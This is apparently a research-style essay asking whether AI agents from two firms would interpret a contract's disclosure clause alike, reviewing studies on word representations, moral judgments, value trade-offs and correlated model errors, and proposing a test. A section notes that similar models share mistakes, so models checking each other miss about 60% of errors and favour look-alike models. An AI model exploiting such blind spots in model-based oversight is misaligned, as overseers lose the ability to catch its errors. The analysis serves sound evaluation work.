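The copies came to agree closely when the next token was frequent, but diverged sharply when it was infrequent and finished less alike than they had been before training. They also converged better on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. A regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported both results.

The comparison with untrained models is less worrying than it sounds, because their initial agreement did not reflect anything they had learned. A more important limitation is that Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions by the token that came next. They therefore show that the copies make different predictions just before a rare token, but not that they interpret the token differently after reading it. The firms' agents will be reading the clause, so their interpretation of it matters more here than their predictions.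 The models were also very small, and the larger ones reconverged faster, which suggests that the problem may shrink with size.

But these copies shared a design and training procedure, and models from two companies would not. The disagreement also extends beyond predicting the next token. When Fehlauer and colleagues had the copies choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, agreement rose and fell in broadly the same phases.

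Models converge well on function words such as "unless" and "any", probably because these words are so common. This is encouraging for part of the clause. Function words don't name anything one can point to, so abstractness alone evidently doesn't prevent agreement, at least about where a word belongs in a sentence.

### Rare words in different models

Bangachev and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between models from different families falls steadily as words become rarer. This is the most direct evidence for such models, because it compares them with each other and concerns representations instead of predictions. Together with the seed study, it is fairly good evidence that models agree less about rare words.

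However, a 2022 study by Lenci and colleagues, cited in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), found that language models agreed less about very frequent words than about words of middle or low frequency. The study covered three generations of models, all older than the ones agents use today. Very frequent words also tend to have many uses, so different models might place them near different words. This could explain why agreement drops for the most frequent words, but it wouldn't mean that agents can safely assume they share the meaning of a rare technical term.

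Models can also react to rarity in the same way without agreeing about what a rare word means. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), every base model (one without further training to follow instructions) gave grammatical sentences a lower likelihood when their words were rarer. From the most to the least frequent words, the log-probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, and by between 2.20 and 2.89 in each model, so rarity had a similar effect on all of them. But two agents that are equally unsure about "quasi-identifier" could still interpret it differently.

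### Is concreteness something that people and models share?

Abstract words pose a different problem, because people can't learn what they mean by seeing or touching a single thing. This is a reason to expect models to differ from people, but a weaker reason to expect two language models to differ from each other, since neither learned even concrete words like "customer" and "parcel" by sight or touch.

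Iaia and colleagues studied how the concreteness of words affects the similarity between people and models. They chose 40 German nouns with related meanings, some concrete and some abstract, and formed all 9,880 possible groups of three. Each of 40 participants picked the odd word out in 247 groups. The researchers used these choices to measure the distance in meaning between words, treating two words as close if people rarely separated them. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these distances with the distances between the word vectors in five models.

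The correlations with people were 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText, two older methods that give each word a single vector. They were lower for the transformer models, at 0.37 and 0.24 for two versions of BERT and 0.14 for GPT-2. To see how much the correlations depended on concreteness, the researchers trained a regression to predict a word's vector from its concreteness rating, and subtracted the prediction from the vector. This reduced the correlations by 20.6% on average. The largest fall, 26% for word2vec, would take its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing the effect of word frequency, word length or spelling similarity never reduced a correlation by more than 7.6%.

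Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. They seem right about concreteness, but ruling out other dimensions is too strong. About four-fifths of the original similarity remained after they removed concreteness, so people and models must have something else in common. It is also unclear how well the method isolates concreteness. In these 40 words, concreteness correlated at 0.93 with imageability (how easily people can picture a word), yet removing imageability had less effect.

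The study doesn't show that models match people better on concrete words than on abstract ones. A model could correctly rank "justice" as more abstract than "table" and still represent justice in an unusual way. The study also doesn't compare the models with each other, and its vectors come from the models' input stage, before they process any context.

### What comes to mind for an abstract word

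The most detailed recent evidence on abstract concepts comes from Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 language models tasks that psychologists had given to people. In one, they asked each model to list four properties or situations that come to mind for an abstract noun. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people can sense or do, emotions and other internal states, social situations, and verbal associations.

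For each of 293 nouns, the researchers calculated what share of a model's answers fell into each of four categories. For each category, they correlated these shares with people's shares across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, they asked for five clues that would help a partner guess the word. In a third, described below, they asked for ratings. The human ceiling is their estimate of the correlation between two separate groups of people.

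| Task | Best correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| List four properties of an abstract noun | 0.375 | 0.974 |
| Give five clues for an abstract word | 0.361 | 0.909 |
| Give five clues for a concrete word | 0.531 | above 0.9 |
| Rate nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.760 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Larger models did no better. On the first task, Gemma-3 scored 0.292 with 12 billion parameters and 0.196 with 27 billion. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, ahead of GPT-5.4 (0.301) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.264). When people sorted the answers of three models by hand, the correlations changed by only about 0.014 on average.

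All 21 models were closer to people on concrete words than on abstract ones, with average scores of about 0.43 and 0.24. Even the best score on concrete words is far below the human ceiling. Models therefore differ from people on both kinds of word, and more so on abstract ones, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, correlated substantially more with each other than with people on abstract words in both experiments, although they come from three different companies. This direct evidence about agreement between models supports the idea that agents share abstract concepts with each other, but counts against the idea that they share them with people.

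If people associate "serious harm" with fear and humiliation, but the firms' agents both associate it with damage and liability, both might refuse a disclosure that would have spared a customer great distress. Comparing the agents wouldn't reveal this mismatch with people, just as it wouldn't reveal mistakes both had learned from a shared corpus.

However, the scores measure agreement only about the kinds of property a word brings to mind. For "justice", one model could list "court" and "judge" and another "equality" and "law", and both might score similarly for verbal association. Two agents with such lists might or might not reach the same verdict on a case. The language model that sorted the answers could also have made the same mistakes with every model's answers, which would make the models look more alike than they are. The researchers' manual check covered the correlations with people,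 but not those between models.

The comparison also doesn't show whether models agree less with each other on abstract words than on concrete ones. On concrete words, the three models correlated with each other about as strongly as with people. On abstract words, they correlated more strongly with each other than with people. But GPT-5.4's correlation with people fell from 0.48 on concrete words to 0.28 on abstract ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.53 to 0.17. Those drops would have created a gap even if the models had also agreed somewhat less with each other.

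### Rating a word instead of describing it

The models did much better when the question named the dimension. In the rating task, they used a scale from 1 to 7 to score how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including emotion, colour and time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.760 with people. The paper gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the model was either somewhat below it or almost at it.

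Size did help here. Gemma-3's score rose from 0.297 with 4 billion parameters to 0.706 with 27 billion, and Llama 3.1's from 0.341 with 8 billion to 0.707 with 70 billion. Most of the improvement came from sensory dimensions such as colour and sound. The small models' ratings of emotional and social content were already fairly close to people's, and these changed little with size.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. They also applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma models and found features whose activity correlated with people's ratings, at 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each comes from the best match among many candidate features. But they fit the general pattern that a model can encode a distinction without using it.

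This suggests that the wording of a clause matters. An agent that has to decide whether harm is "serious" must choose which factors to consider. If the clause named financial loss, distress and how long the effects last, the agent's answer would probably be closer to a person's. It is less certain that two agents' answers would also be closer to each other, since Chlapanis and colleagues describe how similar models are to one another only for the listing tasks.

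### Agreement because neither model knows

Two models can also agree because neither has a real answer. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like an example with colours. The researchers asked 325 people to match 100 words to colours from a board game's set of 480, and tested 162 vision-language models on the same words. These models place words and pictures in a common space, and a model's answer was the colour whose vector was closest to the word's. An answer failed if it lay outside the region expected to contain 95% of people's choices.

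People failed this test 11% of the time for foods and 20% for pop culture. Some families of models did better than people on concrete things. The SigLIP models, for example, failed on only 3% of plants, compared with 13% for people, presumably because a model that picks a typical colour will beat individuals with unusual tastes. The models failed more often on subjective and pop-culture words, and their failure rates varied more from model to model. This variation may be a sign that the models disagree, but it doesn't measure disagreement, because two models can fail equally often on different words.

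For "rage", people usually chose red, but the models' most common answer was a particular blue. They gave the same blue for "apple" and "toad", so the problem isn't limited to abstract words. Some models also chose it for meaningless inputs such as random strings of letters. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues therefore interpret the blue as a default for words that a model doesn't associate with a definite colour.

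Two models that both answer "blue" for "rage" agree perfectly, but this doesn't show how they understand rage. Likewise, two agents might both treat any field they don't recognise as harmless. They would then agree about an obscure quasi-identifier until one of them learned what it was, perhaps from its own firm's documents, and they would start to disagree without warning.

### Emotion words and closeness to people

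One result suggests that abstract concepts may not need special treatment. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects is more similar to a third. They used the answers to build a map of how similar 128 concrete objects are for each model, and compared it with a map based on people's choices. The best predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with wider layers and longer context windows also matched people better.

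The researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "alienation". Largely the same factors predicted a good match with people, and instruction tuning mattered more, with a regression coefficient of 0.235 compared with 0.135 for objects. So the factors that make models more like people on concrete objects seem to do the same for at least one kind of abstract word.

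This doesn't show that models match people as well on emotion words as on objects. Even among the 128 objects, Studdiford and colleagues found a closer match for the more concrete ones. Several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, so greater capability doesn't guarantee a closer match. Models may also match people better on emotion words than on rarer abstract concepts, because people write about love and dread far more often than about whether a disclosure was necessary.

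If both agents' models did become more like people, they would eventually have to become more like each other. We can calculate how close they would have to be. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of ratings, once each set has its average subtracted. If two models both correlate at $r$ with people, the angle between the models is at most twice the angle between either model and people, so their correlation with each other satisfies

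$$r_{AB}\ \ge\ 2r^2-1$$

If two models both matched the best rating score, a correlation of 0.76 with people, their correlation with each other could still be as low as about 0.16. At 0.375, the best score for listing properties, it could be as low as −0.72, so that score doesn't guarantee any agreement between the models. Both models would need a correlation of 0.95 with people to guarantee a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

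Two models can agree much more than this minimum, as the three leading models did on abstract words. But the firms can't infer how much their agents agree from how well each one matches people. They would need studies that compare different models' verdicts on the same cases for rare and abstract terms, and none of the studies described here does that.

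## Do models agree on moral and political concepts?

Two agents can disagree about "serious harm" for three reasons. Their models may encode harm differently, or one may hardly encode it at all. They may encode it alike but draw the line between serious and minor harm in different places, like the two agents that ranked losses identically but used different cut-offs. Or they may agree that a disclosure would prevent serious harm but give that harm different weight against a customer's privacy. The clause makes an exception for serious harm, but agents may still weigh harm against privacy when they judge whether disclosure is "necessary". An agent that gives privacy more weight will probably require stronger proof that nothing short of disclosure would have prevented the harm.

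The theory of natural abstractions does not settle whether values are among the concepts that all capable learners find, so the evidence must come from experiments on models.

### Moral directions inside models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts inside seven open base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

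For each of these five foundations they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios, plus a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms. A foundation's direction in a model is the difference between two average representations:

$$v_{\text{care}}=\operatorname{mean}(h\mid\text{care scenarios})-\operatorname{mean}(h\mid\text{social-norm scenarios})$$

They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, ran them through the models, and measured how far each post lay along each direction. If a model encodes care roughly as people do, posts labelled "care" should lie further along the care direction than non-moral posts.

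Labelled posts scored higher on average than comparison posts in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, but the two groups overlapped a lot. In the median base model, a randomly chosen labelled post scored above a randomly chosen comparison post 61% of the time for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 56% of the time for loyalty, the worst. Guessing would give 50%. Even these figures come from each model's best layer. Yu and colleagues call the models' encoding "isomorphic to human judgment", which seems much too strong. But a single direction derived from tidy artificial scenarios may well miss some of what a model encodes about messy real posts.

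The models arranged the foundations similarly. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In all 14 models loyalty and authority nearly coincided, as the theory suggests, but in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations. So most of the models depart from the theory in the same way. This is only indirect evidence that they share moral concepts, because the comparison uses summary scores, which can match even when two models place individual posts quite differently.

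Yu and colleagues also steered the models along these directions during a questionnaire about moral values. Adding the care direction raised the care score and subtracting it lowered the score, and the other foundations behaved similarly. Scores changed almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The researchers chose the layer with the strongest suitable response each time, which made success more likely, but the result still suggests that the models use these directions.

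However, a push of the same relative size, a tenth of the representation's usual length, raised scores on the five-point scale by about 0.26 in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B but by only 0.14 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

The political results were weaker. People who value care more relative to authority tend to hold liberal views. But when Yu and colleagues pushed the 14 models from authority towards care, only 4 gave more liberal answers to a question about political ideology. The researchers suggest that a single question is a noisy measure, and that post-training discourages models from stating political positions. Three of the four models that shifted were base models, which fits the second explanation, but the other four base models didn't move as expected. Two models can therefore both have a usable direction for care without it affecting their political answers in the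 same way.

### The same cases, judged by several models

Researchers have to ask several models about the same cases to learn whether they call the same ones wrong, because a direction for care doesn't determine a model's answers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares how three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), four smaller open models, and people judged 500 short moral cases, each with two possible answers. Three people judged each case.

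Pairs of frontier models gave the same answer on an average of 91.2% of the cases, compared with 88.1% for pairs of people. Each frontier model matched the majority of people on 88% to 89% of the cases. Two fifths of the cases asked whether something was "reasonable", a word that contracts and laws often use. Half of these were about excuses for not doing one's duty, and the frontier models matched the majority on 88% to 94% of them. The other half were about people's expectations, and the models matched the majority on 82% to 88%.

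The models agreed less with people about the grounds for their judgments. In some cases, people and models also chose their grounds from a fixed list, which included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Where they could choose several, the table gives the overlap, which is the number of grounds both chose as a share of all the grounds either chose. Where they could choose only one, the table gives how often they chose the same one.

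| Question about grounds | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which principles make the action wrong? (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Which principles bear on the excuse? (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why does the excuse succeed or fail? (same choice) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why is the expectation reasonable or not? (same choice) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

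The last column includes the open models, which probably lowers its figures somewhat. Even so, the leading models were closer to each other than to people, as with abstract words. An agent that reaches the same verdict as the firms' lawyers for different reasons may disagree with them on a new case. Machidon and colleagues caution, though, that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

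Agreement of 91% is probably also higher than the firms could expect, because the researchers adapted the cases from ETHICS, a public collection that the models may have seen in training, and kept only short, clear ones.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found similarly high agreement between five frontier models on 100 scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.78 when they answered immediately and 0.79 when they reasoned first. The paper warns that these averages hide a sharp difference between easy and hard scenarios, and the firms are more likely to disagree over the hard ones.

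### One model in six languages

If firm A works in English and firm B in Spanish, their agents may read the clause in different languages. This could matter even if both ran on the same model. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 open models whether actions were permissible, in six languages. On one set of dilemmas they compared the models' answers with judgments from speakers of each language. The score is 1 if a model always matches the majority:

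| Language | Average score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Speakers of each language made these judgments, so the advantage of English isn't just a result of translation or American labels. The models also did slightly better in English than in Chinese on translated dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, though the models did best in Russian.

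The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations that Qwen-3.5-27B gave. The most common kind of reasoning was about consequences in five of the six languages and about duties in the sixth, Hindi. Machidon and colleagues found roughly the reverse when they compared people with models. The two groups tended to agree on verdicts but not on reasons. Stated reasons and verdicts can evidently vary separately, so the firms can't use one to check the other.

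It is less clear that the models' moral boundaries differ between languages. The models may understand Hindi less well, and their explanations in Hindi were also shorter. The weights they give to moral values such as fairness and care also seem to shift between languages, but not in any stable way. On the translated dilemmas, wording that suggested fairness made the models more likely to permit an action in English, Chinese and Russian, but less likely in Spanish. Care had a positive effect on these dilemmas in four of the six languages, but it had no clear effect in any language when the researchers used people's own moral values to predict the models' choices on the native dilemmas.

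Speakers of different languages may also understand the same value differently. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* reports that Mandarin speakers interpreted "equality" in a more mathematical and less social sense than English speakers did, although the samples were small.

### Weighing one value against another

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of how models weigh values. The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that could only be met by trading one value off against the other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.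 The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the two values.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). If $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement on a request $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

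$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\operatorname{SD}\big(r_1^{v},\dots,r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

On over 220,000 requests, about 73%, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. That criterion is easy to meet, because twelve models make 66 pairs. On more than 70,000 requests, about 23%, most of the models diverged substantially.

The models' priorities varied partly by developer. When the models disagreed, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the others, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. The differences between developers were less clear for social equity and justice, the value closest to a political one. Individual models could still differ on such questions. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI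 model stressed social equity and another stressed the market.

The firms can't use these figures to estimate how often their agents would disagree. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to produce conflict, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scores measure how a model replied to a user, not whether it judged a term to apply.

Another part of the study is closer to the firms' situation, because it gave several models the same written rules to apply. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read OpenAI's published rules for its models and judged whether 5,000 replies complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as breaches or unclear, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Any two judges agreed 72% of the time on average. But judges who each flagged 40% of the replies at random would already agree on $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

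$$\kappa=\frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.42$$

The judges therefore achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge found no breach because the curriculum contained nothing false, while another found that the omissions breached the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not oversights. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, so adjusting a single cut-off wouldn't have reconciled them.

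The frontier models in Machidon and colleagues' study scored 0.82 on the same kappa scale. The gap between 0.82 and 0.42 is probably due more to the cases than to the models. Machidon and colleagues chose clear cases with a single question each, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judges had to apply a long document with competing principles to deliberately awkward replies. A clause with a prohibition, an exception and the word "necessary" falls somewhere between these two kinds of task.

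### How post-training could pull models apart

Two models may learn the same uses of "serious harm" in pretraining, their initial training on text, but post-training teaches each which uses to act on. Each developer has its own written principles, examples and ratings of good answers, so two models that start out alike may learn different priorities.

A simple formula shows where this would matter most. A common method rewards the answers a developer prefers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the odds that a model discloses a record rather than withholding it become

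$$\log\frac{p(\text{disclose})}{p(\text{withhold})}=\log\frac{p_0(\text{disclose})}{p_0(\text{withhold})}+\frac{r(\text{disclose})-r(\text{withhold})}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability, $r$ the developer's reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose two identical models start at 50% on a borderline disclosure, and $\beta=0.5$. If one developer's reward favours disclosure by 1 and the other's favours withholding by 1, the models end up disclosing with probabilities of 88% and 12%. If they had both started at 99.9%, the same rewards would leave them at 99.99% and 99.3%. Post-training of this strength leaves clear cases almost untouched and splits the contested ones, which could help explain why models agree on easy moral cases but not on hard ones.

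Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguous rules leave more room for such differences because they create conflicting training signals, which models resolve differently. In line with this, all five of OpenAI's models broke the company's rules on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. The models disagreed even though they were meant to follow the same rules, so using models from the same developer wouldn't guarantee agreement either.

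A direct test would compare base models from several developers with their tuned versions and check whether the tuned versions differed more from each other. Yu and colleagues studied such pairs, but they measured internal structure and the effects of steering, not verdicts on cases. They found that the base models already had directions for all five moral foundations, and that tuning changed these differently in different model families. Tuning made posts about care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and posts about sanctity stand out more in Mistral-7B, but it made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer and the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

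These opposite changes don't show that the families moved apart, because Qwen2.5-7B had the most distinct moral directions of the seven base models and tuning may have brought it closer to the others. Tuning changed little in the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The results do show that different post-training affects moral representations differently, but whether it makes verdicts diverge remains to be tested. The differences Zhang and colleagues found between developers can't settle this because, as they note, pretraining data could also explain them. The same is true of the political features that appeared in only one of two model families.

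### People also differ

The firms' managers may not share a concept of serious harm either, but people still make contracts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much concepts vary between people. They asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and the other half judged politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions about one animal or politician twice, and the two answers matched in 88% of cases.

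The researchers then grouped people whose answers were similar enough to count as the same concept. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives such as "smart" applied, found similar numbers of groups.

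People were mostly unaware of this. They expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Even people who gave rare answers usually thought they were in the majority.

Marti and colleagues measured something closer to a similarity score than to agreement about which things a concept applies to, so their results are easy to over-interpret as a baseline for contracts. Two people may disagree about what a finch resembles and still pick out the same birds as finches, and people who know of Abraham Lincoln apply his name to the same man.

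When people do apply a term differently, a court can settle which meaning to use, or they can defer to experts. Marti and colleagues mention a tax case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable, because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning, not its botanical one.

### Is it enough to agree as well as people do?

The firms' agents would still have disputes even if they agreed as often as people do. On Machidon and colleagues' cases, frontier models agreed more often than people did, at 91.2% compared with 88.1%. But if disagreements were independent from case to case, two such models would have an 84% chance of disagreeing at least once in 20 cases, and two people a 92% chance. People can live with this rate because they expect to talk about difficult cases, ask a lawyer or go to court. An agent that releases a file within seconds does none of these things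 unless someone has arranged for it, and nobody can take back a disclosure.

A disagreement over a term can also have worse consequences when an agent applies it than when people do. A firm's staff will interpret "serious harm" in several ways, and a colleague may object to an unusual reading before it does much damage, but an agent may apply one reading to every case it handles. If it counts a week's lost wages as serious harm and the other firm doesn't, it could breach the clause hundreds of times before anyone notices.

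The comparison also uses the wrong people, since Machidon and colleagues' annotators judged everyday moral cases and had no contract with one another. The firms need to know how often their own staff would disagree about disclosures like those the clause covers, and whether their agents would disagree less often on the same cases. If the agents did, the reply would justify using them for the routine decisions that staff now make without consulting anyone, but not letting them decide alone in cases that staff would take to a lawyer.

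## How could two agents test whether they share the terms of an agreement?

The two firms would have to test their agents to find out how often the agents would disagree about disclosures. If both models are open, an overall similarity score is much easier to get than several hundred verdicts, so the first question is whether such a score would be enough.

### Does similarity predict cooperation?

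Potter and colleagues studied 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They paired each model with itself and with every other model, making 276 pairings, and averaged linear CKA over all pairs of layers for each pairing. Each pairing then played eight games. Four required cooperation, and in the other four the models brainstormed together before writing something such as a haiku.

In one cooperative game, a model picks a secret word beginning with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and its partner guesses the word. The similarity of the two models' internal representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), ranged from 0.106 to 0.92 across pairs. A regression that adjusted for the models' skill at the game predicted about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing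 money. Their joint writing was less varied, though not noticeably worse.

Potter and colleagues found that similarity still predicted cooperation after they controlled for the gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge test. It was also a stronger predictor than whether the models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) or differed in size. In the money games, similarity mattered even after they controlled for how close the models' choices were. The exception was a game in which each player tries to name two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers. The effect there was already small, and it disappeared under that control.

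This is still an association. Overlapping training data, which the researchers could not measure, might make two models both more alike and better at guessing each other's words. The score is also an imprecise way to choose a partner. Two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3, had the lowest score, and phi-4 paired with itself had the highest. Two candidate models might differ by only 0.1 in their CKA with a given partner, and a difference of that size is associated with about 8% more correct guesses.

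More importantly, the games don't involve disputed terms. In one round a model chose the word "Moon" and gave the hint "Night", and its partner guessed "Midnight". That fits the hint equally well and was wrong only because the first model had chosen a different word. Success depends on having the same associations, which is consistent with the finding that similarity in the first third of the layers predicted cooperation best. Two agents could associate "harm" with all the same words and still set different cut-offs for "serious". The firms could reasonably use a score to shortlist models, but not to check whether two models mean the same thing by a term.

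### When both agents make the same mistake

Comparing verdicts directly is better, but it can't reveal a mistake that both agents make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' mistakes coincide. Like Fleiss' kappa, its score is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two models achieve. But it defines chance as how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same answer. For example, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2/3\approx65\%$ of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 80%, their score is about 0.42.

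Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. The questions were all multiple-choice, with known answers, so the result may not apply to a term like "necessary". Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

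Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$, the share of one judge's errors that another also makes is

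$$p+\rho(1-p)=0.08+0.56\times0.92\approx0.60$$

If two firms' agents erred like this, the firms would miss about 60% of each agent's mistakes if they only compared the agents with each other. On a second dataset, the judges were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60, which raises the share of mistakes missed to about 70%.

Adding more models wouldn't reliably fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A model acting as arbiter might also be biased. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

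*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how agents might apply a clause. It compared two kinds of automated judge that applied written marking criteria. The judges agreed with each other more than with human raters and made the same errors. The paper suggests that they may have read the criteria too literally or missed unwritten conventions, but its data can't separate these causes. Both problems seem likely with a contract, so the firms' staff also need to judge some of the cases.

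### A test of one term

The test below is a proposal built from standard statistics, not an established procedure. It checks each term separately, because two agents can reach the same decision for different reasons. Agent A might release a table because it thinks the postcodes identify nobody, while agent B might think the postcodes do identify people but release the table anyway because it thinks this prevents serious harm.

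1. The firms collect cases from their own records of past disclosure requests, and sort them into ordinary cases, cases that involve the rare term, and borderline cases.
2. They test many more rare and borderline cases than a random sample would contain.
3. Each agent receives the clause and one case at a time, and answers whether the term applies, doesn't apply or is unclear. It doesn't see the other agent's answers. A few staff from each firm judge the same cases separately.
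4. The firms compare the verdicts within each type of case, and only then work out an overall rate.

Past records will contain few borderline cases, so the firms would have to write more of them. They could change a single fact at a time, for example by raising a customer's loss from 50 euros to 5,000, or force a trade-off between two values, as Zhang and colleagues did. Zhang's team had three different models write the requests, because each model favoured certain topics and styles. Using several models would help here too, since an agent's own model might not think of the cases it misreads.

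Some borderline cases involve words that nobody thought needed defining. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes a market on whether a football announcer would say "turf". He said that a player "turfs him".

The nearest published method is by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask a group of raters whether a rule permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The two answers give each rater a score of 1 (permitted), 0 (prohibited) or 0.5 (undecided). If $\bar x$ is the average score for a case, the disagreement is

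$$d=4\,\bar x\,(1-\bar x)$$

which is 0 if all raters give the same definite answer and 1 if they split evenly. It is also 1 if every rater is undecided, but Dong and colleagues show how to separate the two situations. The difference matters to the firms, because an undecided agent can stop and ask a person, while two confident agents with opposite verdicts will both go ahead.

Testing the clause on cases would probably tell the firms more about its ambiguity than asking a model to rate it directly. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 rules about speech at universities. Scores from simulated raters judging actual cases had only a moderate rank correlation with scores from people (0.48), but a model's direct ratings did much worse. On another set of rules, which the researchers had written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, direct ratings put the rules in almost the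 reverse of the right order.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose the agents agree on all of 300 randomly chosen cases. If their true rate of disagreement were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest $p$ for which the chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1\%$$

Two agents can stay well within the bound and still often disagree on the cases likely to end in a dispute. Suppose that 2% of cases are borderline, and that these are the ones likely to be disputed. If the agents disagree on 30% of them and on nothing else, they disagree on $0.02\times0.30=0.6\%$ of all cases. A random sample of 300 would contain about six borderline cases, and would show no disagreement 16% of the time.

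| Sample of 300 cases | Borderline cases | Disagreements expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | about 6 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Half borderline by design | 150 | 45 | practically zero |

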